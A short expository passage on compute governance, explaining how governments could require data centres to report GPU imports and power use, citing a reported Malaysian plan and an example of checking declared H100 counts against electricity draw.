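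When developers use their own data centres, no cloud provider can report their use, but governments can require the data centres to report it. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Regulators could then compare the two figures. For example, 1,000 H100s need roughly one to two megawatts, including servers and cooling, so an operator that declared that many but steadily drew five megawatts would have to explain the difference.
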